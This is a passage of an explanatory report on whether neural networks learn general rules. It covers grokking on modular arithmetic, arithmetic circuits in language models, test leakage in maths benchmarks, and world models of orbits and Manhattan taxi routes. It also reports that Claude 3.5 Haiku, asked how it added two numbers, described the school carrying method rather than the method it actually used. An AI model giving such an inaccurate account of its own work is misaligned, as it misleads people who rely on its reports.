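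Experiments supported several of the theory's predictions. As the number of examples grew, networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while networks using the general method did not. The theory also implied that a network could lose the rule after learning it. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they were 100% accurate, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the rest of the table dropped almost to zero, even though the smaller set contained only correct sums that the network already got right. As predicted, the threshold didn't depend on the strength of the penalty. Near the threshold, training can also end with neither method dominant. At least 6 of 200 runs, on 1,500 to 2,050 sums each, finished with middling accuracy on unseen sums,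 including one at 83%.

How much of the table a network needs to generalise depends on the table's size and how long the network trains. With a modulus of 113, Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on 10% or 20% of the table did not generalise within 40,000 passes. Those trained on 30% to 50% grokked, and those trained on 60% or more generalised at once, by the same method. With a modulus of 401, 20% was enough for immediate generalisation, presumably because it amounts to over 32,000 sums. With a modulus of 53, networks trained on 30% generalised only when the researchers made the penalty five times stronger.

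Near the lower limit, a network with less data takes longer to train but still becomes fully accurate. Power and colleagues measured this on a table of permutations (reorderings) of five objects. When the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, each percentage point less lengthened the median training time by 40% to 50%. At that rate, training on 25% would take five to eight times as long as training on 30%. The network can still become fully accurate because one rule covers every missing sum, whereas in the bird app a missing rare kind lowers accuracy however long the training lasts.

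Weight decay can't be the whole explanation. The network trained on division for a million steps generalised without it, although Nanda and colleagues' networks never did so without it or a substitute. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete and suspect that the training procedure mildly favours efficient solutions. That would also help explain why the image networks in the random-label experiment still generalised with weight decay and every similar measure switched off.

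### Clocks, pizzas and other methods

When Nanda and colleagues trained networks with weight decay, every one that generalised used some version of the rotation method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the clock method. They found a second method in networks of a slightly different design, trained on addition modulo 59.

The pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. The score becomes

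|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The extra factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. With a modulus of 7 and k = 1, the right answer to 5 + 4 scores 0.90, while the right answer to 5 + 1 scores only 0.22. The clock method gives both a score of 1. Inputs directly opposite each other are the worst case, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. On a twelve-hour face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 but a different sum.

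A network can make up for this by using several circles with different weak spots. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. Restoring three fainter circles brought it back to 100%. A clock network needed only three circles to reach 100%.

Which method a network learned depended on details of its design. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between zero and its normal level. Networks with strong attention, which makes multiplication easy, learned clocks. Weak attention led to pizzas, which need only absolute values that ordinary layers can easily compute. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn clocks.

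Many networks used neither method. By a strict test, only about 34% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers. Others arranged them along lines or twisted curves, and the researchers left most of these unexplained. You therefore can't tell which method a network uses from a perfect score on the test sums.

Some of the apparent variety in the algorithms networks learn may come from how researchers describe them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper, claims that one abstract algorithm covers modular addition. Multiplication is a clearer example. Earlier analyses suggested that networks multiply by a different and less readable method, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that they turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is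 a power of 3. Since 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so this equals 3³, or 6. Multiplying 5 by 4 therefore becomes adding the exponents 5 and 4 on a clock with six hours, which gives 3. To see this, the researchers had to look for waves in the exponents instead of in the numbers themselves.

The same waves also appear in another type of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that grokked modular addition from pictures of the numbers. The generator also used trigonometric identities.

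### What the rule doesn't cover

The network in Nanda and colleagues' experiment has symbols for only 113 numbers, so it can't attempt 150 + 7. It also can't switch to a different modulus without more training. The test sums were new combinations of numbers that had already appeared in training. Each number appears about 68 times on average in the 3,830 training sums, so training had many chances to put its symbol in the right place on the circle. If the training sums had never included 60, nothing would have put its symbol in the right place, and the network would have had no basis for adding it.

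So the network learned a rule that a mathematician can write down and check, and the rule is exact within the table. Learning it is not the same as knowing what numbers are. Multiplication modulo 7 without the zero has the same table as addition modulo 6 with the symbols renamed, so a network that receives only arbitrary symbols cannot tell them apart. Language models face a different problem because they read ordinary numbers written in digits.

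Grokking is a delay in generalising, and it does not require a rule of this kind. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression, the fitting of a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that grokking became weaker as the number of inputs to be added rose from two to five.

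### Grokking in large language models

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that prolonged training might cause grokking in language models as companies run out of new text. This extrapolates from small tasks, and there are two reasons to doubt that a whole language model would behave like the network above.

The small networks go over the same few thousand sums thousands of times, while a language model sees most of its training text about once. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on a constant supply of new five-digit sums, its performance on training sums and unseen sums improved together. It grokked only when they restricted it to 700 examples. Varma and colleagues point out that a sudden jump requires an inefficient method that the network learns quickly and an efficient one that it learns slowly, with nothing in between. A language model has to learn spelling, grammar,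 arithmetic and much else, probably at many different speeds.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights that sends each piece of text through only some of its components, called experts. They compared ten copies of the model saved at different points in training. They counted a passage as memorised once the model's loss on it had become low and stayed low. They measured generalisation with public tests of mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge, after light fine-tuning. The model as a whole showed no grokking. But when they matched groups of passages with similar test questions, performance on the questions rose some time after the loss on the passages had levelled off. The delay was longer for passages that the model took longer to fit.

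This "local grokking" is weaker evidence than the name suggests. A model can have a low loss on a passage because it predicts well, without having memorised it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss may level off before the model has trained on some of the text. They also grouped the test questions by when the model's answers became consistently right, so some of the sudden rise in each group's accuracy comes from the grouping. Their observations of the experts are less open to this objection. Different passages increasingly took similar routes through the model after the training loss had levelled off, so its internal processing was still changing. Nobody has yet worked out a rule from those routes the way Nanda and colleagues did from the circle.

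## Arithmetic and mathematics problems in large language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, whereas Nanda and colleagues trained their small network on a single table of sums. Language models train to predict the next token, and in some passages that token is the answer to a sum. A model that predicts it correctly might have memorised the sum, learned the column method that schools teach, or developed a different method.

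### Many narrow rules instead of one method

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated how four open models do arithmetic. They studied Llama3-8B most closely. It has 8 billion weights and reads every whole number from 0 to 1,000 as a single token. They gave it short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and kept those it answered correctly.

To find the important components, the researchers ran the model on one problem but replaced a single component's output with its output on another problem, such as 21 + 17. They counted the component as important if this made the right answer to the first problem less likely. The important components formed a small circuit. A few attention components copy the numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign, and the middle and late layers work out the answer there. When the researchers set everything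 outside the circuit to average values, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance by their measure.

About 200 units, or neurons, in each of those layers (1.5% of the layer) were enough to produce the right answers. Each of these neurons responds to a pattern in the numbers, and many directly raise the scores of answers that fit it. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to simple rules of this kind, which they call heuristics.

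No single heuristic determines the answer. For 226 − 68, the neuron for results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. If we add two hypothetical neurons, one that promotes answers ending in 8 and another that promotes answers from 130 to 160, then 158 is the only answer that all three promote.

To test whether the model depends on the heuristics, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the heuristic applies to, and by less on other problems. Accuracy did not drop to zero because the remaining heuristics still supported the right answer. It fell much further when the researchers switched off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem.

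The models have learned something that generalises, but it is a patchwork of heuristics of the kind Freeborn describes. There are about 500,000 ways to add two whole numbers with a total of 1,000 or less, and one neuron can help with thousands of them, so the models are not using a lookup table. They are also not using the school method of working through the digits one column at a time and carrying, because the heuristics act in no particular order and the models receive a number such as 226 as one symbol rather than as separate digits.

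Nikankin and colleagues also asked why the patchwork of heuristics sometimes fails. A shortage of applicable heuristics doesn't seem to be the cause, since on average more neurons applied to the 50 sampled problems the model got wrong than to 50 it got right. However, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support in the failed cases. Some neurons respond to most problems that fit their pattern but miss a few. The sample and the difference are both small, but if this explanation is right, an engineer could not fix these errors by correcting a single faulty rule.

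The patchwork of heuristics also formed differently from the circle method in the small network. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B, another open model, at points between 23,000 and 143,000 training steps. The heuristics accumulated gradually and accounted for most of the model's arithmetic from the earliest point examined, so they did not suddenly replace an older method. The researchers warn that people chose the categories of heuristic, and that models reading numbers digit by digit may calculate differently.

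### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59 using two paths that run at the same time. One path estimates the size of the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives something near 92. The other finds the last digit by adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

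Two paths, one estimating the total and the other finding its last digit, can together give an exact answer because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. The estimate only has to fall within 5 of the true total. A larger error would produce an answer with the right last digit that is wrong by at least ten.

The last-digit path uses a memorised table of sums of one-digit numbers. This table has only 100 entries, and most people know it by heart, whereas storing every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 would take 10,000. The model also uses the small table where no sum is visible. In one example, it predicted the publication year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The internal pattern for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active during this prediction. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted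 1998 instead. Stored answers can't easily explain why the model uses the same piece of arithmetic for this citation as for 36 + 59.

When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method, including carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to calculate without them. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence of the rule it uses. However, the tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and at the time researchers needed hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

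### Why standard training fails at long multiplication

Estimates and last digits don't go far in long multiplication, because each digit in the middle of the answer depends on many digits of the question. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied products of two four-digit numbers. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. The total for position k of the answer is

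Tₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + (carry from position k − 1).

The last digit of Tₖ goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry. The table shows the steps for one of the researchers' examples, 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965.

| Position from the right | Products to add | Total with carry | Digit of the answer | Next carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1×1 + 3×5 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
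| 2 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 3×5 + 8×0 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | none | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers, using 80,800 of the 81 million possible products, or about one in a thousand. It wrote its answers from right to left, so that each carry came before the digit that needs it. After standard training it got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. It soon learned the first digit and the last two, and later the third from the end, but it never learned the four in between. Going through the training data 60 times instead of 13 didn't help, nor did using twelve layers. Bai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a model with 2 billion weights stalled at 95%.

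Two changes to the training made the small network succeed. In one, the training examples at first included the written working. The researchers then removed eight tokens of the working at each pass through the data, until only the question and the answer remained and the network had to do the missing steps internally. It got all 1,000 test products right. (A clean run of that length still allows a true error rate of up to about 0.3%.)

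In the other, the network never received the working. Instead, at each digit of the answer it also had to predict the total in the table's third column. The training program minimised

loss on the answer + λ × average of (predicted total − true total)²,

where λ sets how much the totals count. This network reached 99%.

The two-layer design could therefore multiply, but standard training had failed to find weights that do it. In the network trained with the working, the first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the products at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer retrieves the products needed for the next digit. A probe could read the running totals from this network much more accurately than from the one that failed. The successful network also represents digits with waves like those in the modular-addition network. It clearly learned a transferable principle from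 a tiny share of the cases, but only after people trained it on the intermediate steps.

Bai and colleagues blame the distance between the digits that have to interact, which standard training doesn't teach a transformer to bridge. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that the distance comes from writing the digits in a single line. If the products of digit pairs are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication uses only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 weights is enough. But choosing the grid gives the network part of the method. On either account, a hint about the structure of the problem helped, while more layers and more passes through the same examples did not.

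These results concern multiplication that a model does internally. In everyday use, a language model can also write out the steps or run a calculator program, and Bai and colleagues note that recent commercial models that multiply correctly may be using such tools. A correct answer from one of these models therefore doesn't show that its weights contain a method for multiplying.

### School problems with new wording and new numbers

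Researchers can also test a model without examining its internals, by rewriting problems that may have been in its training data. In 2024 two teams did this with GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Each problem takes a few steps of basic arithmetic to solve. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95% on the GSM8K test questions. But those questions were on the internet, where companies collect training text, so some of the success might have come from memorised answers. Researchers call the presence of test questions in training data leakage or contamination.

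Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write new problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. They kept the 1,205 problems that passed their checks and called the set GSM1k. Volunteers asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than the GSM8K ones, so the new ones were not harder.

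The worst models scored 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Small and medium-sized models from the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size, while the strongest GPT, Gemini and Claude models scored about the same on both tests. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the difference between scores on two test sets of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A drop of 2 points could therefore easily be due to chance, but a drop of 8 is very unlikely to be.

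Even the models whose scores fell most had learned more than the answers to the old problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems. Mistral Large showed no drop, although its smaller relatives did. The researchers thought it unlikely that Mistral had kept the test questions out of the training data for its largest model only, and concluded that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it was also trained on the old ones. If so, a model could have memorised a question and also be able to solve it without recalling the answer.

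*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. One GSM8K question asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a 3-page letter to two friends twice a week. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. A new version could have him send 5 pages to three friends, which makes the answer 1,560. A solver that has learned the method should do equally well on both versions.

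The researchers tested 25 models on the 50 resulting sets of 100 questions. Most scored lower than on the original 100 questions. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B and larger for Gemma2-9B, Mathstral-7B and the Phi-3 models. Changing the names in a question lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers. As the researchers added steps to the problems, accuracy fell and varied more from set to set.

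Mirzadeh and colleagues then added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer. In the problem about James, for example, the clause might say that each letter takes four days to arrive. Accuracy fell substantially for every leading model in the study, by up to 65%. Putting worked examples with similar clauses into the prompt did not fix this. Nearly every number in an ordinary school problem is needed, so using all the numbers is a shortcut that works on GSM8K itself. Mirzadeh and colleagues go further and conclude that the models imitate steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

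### How much of the drop is chance

Some of the evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it telling that a model's score varied across the 50 sets, by over 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Suppose a model gets each question right with probability 0.8. Its score on 100 questions then has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

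or 4 points, and the best of 50 such scores will beat the worst by about 18 points on average. The real figure should be somewhat lower, because some templates are easy and others hard, but gaps of 12 and 15 points are roughly what an 80% solver would produce however it works. The same formula explains why scores varied more on longer problems. The standard deviation is 2.2 points at 95% accuracy and 4.9 at 60%, so the spread has to grow as accuracy falls.

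A decline in accuracy as the number of steps grows doesn't prove imitation either. Someone who knows the rules fully but gets each step right 98% of the time will solve about 96% of two-step problems and 85% of eight-step problems.

The drop from the original questions is harder to dismiss. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the rewritten sets. If each model were equally likely to score higher or lower, independently of the others, the chance of at least 21 scoring higher would be about 1 in 2,000. But all the models answered the same 100 questions, and if those happened to be slightly easier than their rewritten versions, every model would tend to score higher on them. The size of the numbers in the questions could cause such a difference. Zhang, Da and colleagues cite evidence that models do worse on otherwise identical problems with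 larger numbers, and they discarded some of their own problems to match the size of GSM8K's answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues also chose number ranges close to the originals and checked that the models could handle the arithmetic.

These objections don't explain the effect of the irrelevant clause. The loss of up to 65% is too large to be sampling error, and the clause doesn't change the necessary calculation. But the loss may not prove a lack of reasoning, since a model could fail to identify the relevant facts and still be able to calculate correctly from them.

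### Detecting questions that leaked into training

A drop on rewritten problems suggests leakage but doesn't prove it. Zhang, Da and colleagues tested for leakage more directly by measuring the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to drop further on GSM1k, but the relation was loose. One of the models with the largest drops did not assign the old questions an especially high probability. Other models assigned them a high probability and did not drop, and their public training data did contain a few GSM8K questions. Companies can also tune a model towards a test without copying it, by collecting similar problems or by releasing whichever version scores best.

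Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested for memorisation without access to the training data. They made small changes to the input, of a kind a person would ignore, and increased them step by step. A model that has memorised a passage tends to fail abruptly once the text no longer matches, while a model that has learned the general pattern gets worse gradually. GPT-4o failed abruptly when completing a Shakespeare poem, but got worse gradually on a news article too recent to be in its training data. The researchers scored each model by its largest drop in performance between consecutive steps.

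Djiré and colleagues applied the method to eight open models that write computer code, using 19 collections of test problems. StarCoder, whose training data included the APPS collection of programming problems, had drops of up to 0.8 on APPS, while QwenCoder's drops stayed below 0.4 on most collections. But all the models had small drops on CVEFixes and Defects4J, two collections that many researchers suspect have leaked into training data. The drops were below 0.1 on CVEFixes and between 0.2 and 0.4 on Defects4J. Public test questions may therefore distort results less than people fear. Djiré and colleagues point out that a large drop is ambiguous, because a model that never learned how to solve a type of problem will also fail when its wording changes. The study covers code, so it is only indirect evidence about mathematics.

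### A question about Alice's sisters

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, improved a great deal after 2024. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) tested some early reasoning models by asking how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers changed only N and M, keeping both at 7 or below, and asked each version at least 30 times.

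GPT-4, an older model without this kind of reasoning, was right nearly every time on one version and almost never on another. Chance can't produce a difference like that over 60 attempts per version, so the result avoids the main statistical weakness of GSM-Symbolic. The models reliably answered a second question, how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer, M + 1, and involves the same numbers. They could therefore read the numbers and add 1, but whether they worked out that Alice counts as a sister depended on which numbers were in the question.

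The reasoning models did clearly better on average, but the results of o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still varied strongly between versions of these problems. Leakage may also hide the weakness, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on versions published before its release than on newer ones. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on such problems raised its accuracy from zero to a high level, so training on a test can easily create an impression of general skill.

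So by early 2025, when the last of those three came out, the gap on rewritten problems had shrunk for reasoning models but had not closed. Much stronger models have been released since, and we can't tell from results on o3-mini how they would do. A fair test would also need new problems, because the one about Alice and her brothers has been online for some time and newer models may have been trained on it.

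### Unpublished and unsolved problems

Progress on hard problems with unpublished answers suggests the opposite. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of such problems written by mathematicians. Its hardest level is Tier 4. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and it then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives OpenAI's own figure of 98%.

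The two scores are not strictly comparable. The first is for the original 50 problems, and the second is for 43 problems in a version that Epoch AI had corrected after finding many errors. The corrections alone would have raised the scores somewhat. Still, the failure rate fell from about 95% to 2.4% in 14 months. That is a factor of 40, or about one and a half nines, and most of the nines in this report took far longer to gain.

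If Epoch AI's problems stayed private, the rise can't come from the simplest form of memorisation, in which the model stores test questions with their answers. The rise is also far larger than the 8-point gap between scores on old and new school problems for the worst models of 2024. Keeping problems private is difficult, though, because anyone who tests a commercial model has to share the questions with the company that runs it. Zhang, Da and colleagues had to send the GSM1k questions to the companies' computers and trust them not to train on the questions.

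A familiar technique may also solve a private problem. A model that has stored thousands of proofs and methods can combine the right ones, much like the student in Sutskever's comparison who has practised for 10,000 hours. This is a form of generalisation, and many mathematicians spend much of their working day doing it. But solving such a problem doesn't show how the model would handle one that no known method solves, or whether it would get every version of an easy question right.

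Live Science also reports doubts about how companies obtain such scores. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, noticed that OpenAI had changed several of Astra's published results after the launch. They suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with small changes to the prompt, the surrounding software or the computing power until the score peaks. They were criticising OpenAI's reporting in general, and their criticism does not show that the FrontierMath result is wrong. Live Science adds that Astra, despite its near-perfect mathematics score, did worse than its predecessor on independent tests of customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents.

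Unsolved problems offer a different safeguard, because they have no known answer to leak. Epoch AI also has a set of these, which working mathematicians contributed, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the many questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, including those still open. However, a problem may be listed as open only because the people who listed it don't know of a solution, and a model trained on a large share of the mathematical literature might reproduce one from a forgotten paper. Before accepting an announced proof, mathematicians therefore have to check that it is right, search for earlier versions, and find out how much help people gave. A few confirmed successes would also be weak evidence of reliability unless the company disclosed how many problems the model had attempted.

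## Planetary orbits and hurricanes as tests of learning physics

Physics offers a stricter test of whether a network has learned a transferable principle, because researchers can work out the right answer for cases of any kind. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its star is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The same law covers tides, falling stones and spacecraft, so a network that had learned it from planets should be able to use it elsewhere.

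One can predict the positions of planets very well without this law. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse, which gave accurate positions but no forces. Newton later derived the ellipses from his law. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law.

### From positions to forces

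The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and wrote each one as a list of positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is. It could also continue an orbit for 100 steps with small errors.

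They then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the moments, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they used about 9,000 simulated systems for training and 1,000 for testing, and asked only for the size of the force. A planet's path barely depends on its own mass, so the positions alone do not determine the size of the force. They therefore included two labelled moments from each test system in the training data, which left only the distance to vary.

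The researchers used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law the network's predictions implied. They ran it on five samples of those predictions.

| Source of the forces | Formula, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Network, sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Network, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
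| Network, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Network, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. To check that the search works, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple program that predicts each new case from the two most similar known ones. The search recovered Newton's law from that program's predictions all five times.

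Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network uses different rules for different samples. That may read too much into the formulas. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and if the predictions follow no simple law, it will fit their errors with a different one each time. The experiment does show that the network failed to apply Newton's law, even with labelled examples of the force to learn from. The comparison program had an easier task, though, because it received the masses and velocities directly.

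Three commercial language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did badly on a small version of the task. Their training text must have included Newton's law many times, but the prompt did not identify the numbers they had to predict as forces.

### The inductive bias probe, step by step

Predicting forces is only one task, and a network might fail at it for an incidental reason, so Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is the assumption a learner uses to choose when several answers fit the data. For example, someone who continues 2, 4, 6 with 8 is assuming equal steps.

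The method is easiest to follow on another of their examples, a marker that moves along a line of five positions. It starts at position 1, R moves it one place to the right, and L moves it one place to the left. A network first trains on long lists of legal moves. The probe then works as follows:

1. The researchers choose the assumption to test, here that only the marker's current position matters.
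2. They toss a coin for each of the five positions to label it 0 or 1, and give each of 100 lists of moves the label of the position where it ends.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples.
4. They let the copy label lists that it has not seen.
5. They repeat this with new coin tosses until they have 100 copies, and compare the copies' answers.

The lists R and RRL both end at position 2. If the network relies on position, every copy should give them the same label, whatever the coin tosses were. R and RR end at different positions, so their labels should differ in about half of the tasks. This gives two scores:

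same-state score = how often lists with the same end position get the same label,

different-state score = 1 − how often lists with different end positions get the same label.

The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They need both because a network that gave every input the label 1 would get a perfect same-state score.

On the five-position line, the transformer's top-ranked next move was always legal, but it scored only 0.48 and 0.68, while an older design, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time, and it scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on games had not made the network more likely to sort positions by the board. The trained network tended to treat two different boards as alike when they allowed the same next moves, because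 its original task did not require it to tell them apart.

The model still seems to have learned something about the board. When fine-tuned to decide which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that started from random weights. The earlier Othello experiments, in which altering the internal board changed the predicted moves, also suggest that such networks keep track of the discs. They may need more than 100 examples to use that information for a new task.

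In the orbit version, the answers can be numbers other than 0 or 1, so the researchers measured how far apart the answers were. Newton's law depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the new tasks were simple functions of these. The network often gave similar answers for systems in very different states, and it also often gave different answers when the states were nearly the same.

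### Why the network may have stopped at Kepler

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the orbit network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. As with the numbers in the modular-addition network, the input did not show which symbols stood for neighbouring bins. Liu and colleagues found that, in the trained network, the best simple readout of a coordinate from its symbols explained only 86% of the variation. Such imprecise positions would make it hard for the network to calculate a distance, let alone 1/r².

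They then trained networks on the plain coordinates and varied how many past positions each network received. When a network received 100 positions, its internal numbers explained 99.8% of the variation in the dimensions of the ellipse and about 90% of the variation in the force. When it received only two, those numbers explained about 90% for the ellipse and 99.9% for the force.

Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time step Δt,

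next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt²,

and gravity determines the acceleration from the current position. The networks with longer histories predicted better, however, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. Training for accurate positions can therefore favour Kepler's method over Newton's.

An ellipse is still a transferable principle, since it works for planets the network has never seen, but it doesn't cover forces. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the network that computes forces would cope with radically new situations, but they did not test this, and every star in their simulations had the same mass. Their evidence that this network computes forces comes only from readouts. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) warns that a simple readout can recover a quantity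 that accounts for only a small share of the variation inside a network.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

A year earlier, the same group had found a similar gap between prediction and structure. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan where real taxi rides began and ended. Nearly 100% of the next turns the networks predicted were legal. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of the pairs of places that were not in its training data.

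Checking whether the network's turns are legal is a weak test, as the researchers show with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 places high. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full. The researchers therefore added detours, replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. Without detours, 99% of the routes from the shortest-route network were valid. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, 69% were valid, and with a 10% chance only 8% were.

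The training routes averaged about 40 turns, so replacing 1% of turns with detours would affect roughly a third of rides. About a third of rides failed, which suggests that a single detour was enough to ruin most of the rides that met one. This network was trained on shortest routes, which contain no wrong turns, so it had no examples of how to recover from one. A network trained on wandering routes still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced.

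Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by the directions from the network trained on wandering routes. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist, and they concluded that the network was far from recovering the real map.

### A correct map that the network sometimes loses its place on

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, object that a network can hold the right structure and still behave as if it did not. They looked inside the wandering-route network and found an accurate map. When the taxi was at an intersection, they could identify which one from the network's internal numbers at least 90% of the time, for 99.6% of intersections. For most streets, they could also recover which intersection came next.

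They then edited the network's internal representation of the taxi's position to put it at a different intersection, one move from its destination. For 94% of the intersections they tested, the network usually chose the right move from there. As in the Othello experiment, this is stronger evidence than a readout.

The errors occurred because the network stores over 4,500 intersections in a small part of its internal space, so their patterns overlap. Normally the pattern for the taxi's true position is the strongest. It weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination, and the pattern for a wrong intersection can then lead to a turn that is illegal at the true position. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the impossible map. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern for the true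 position, the share of rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in a harsh version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

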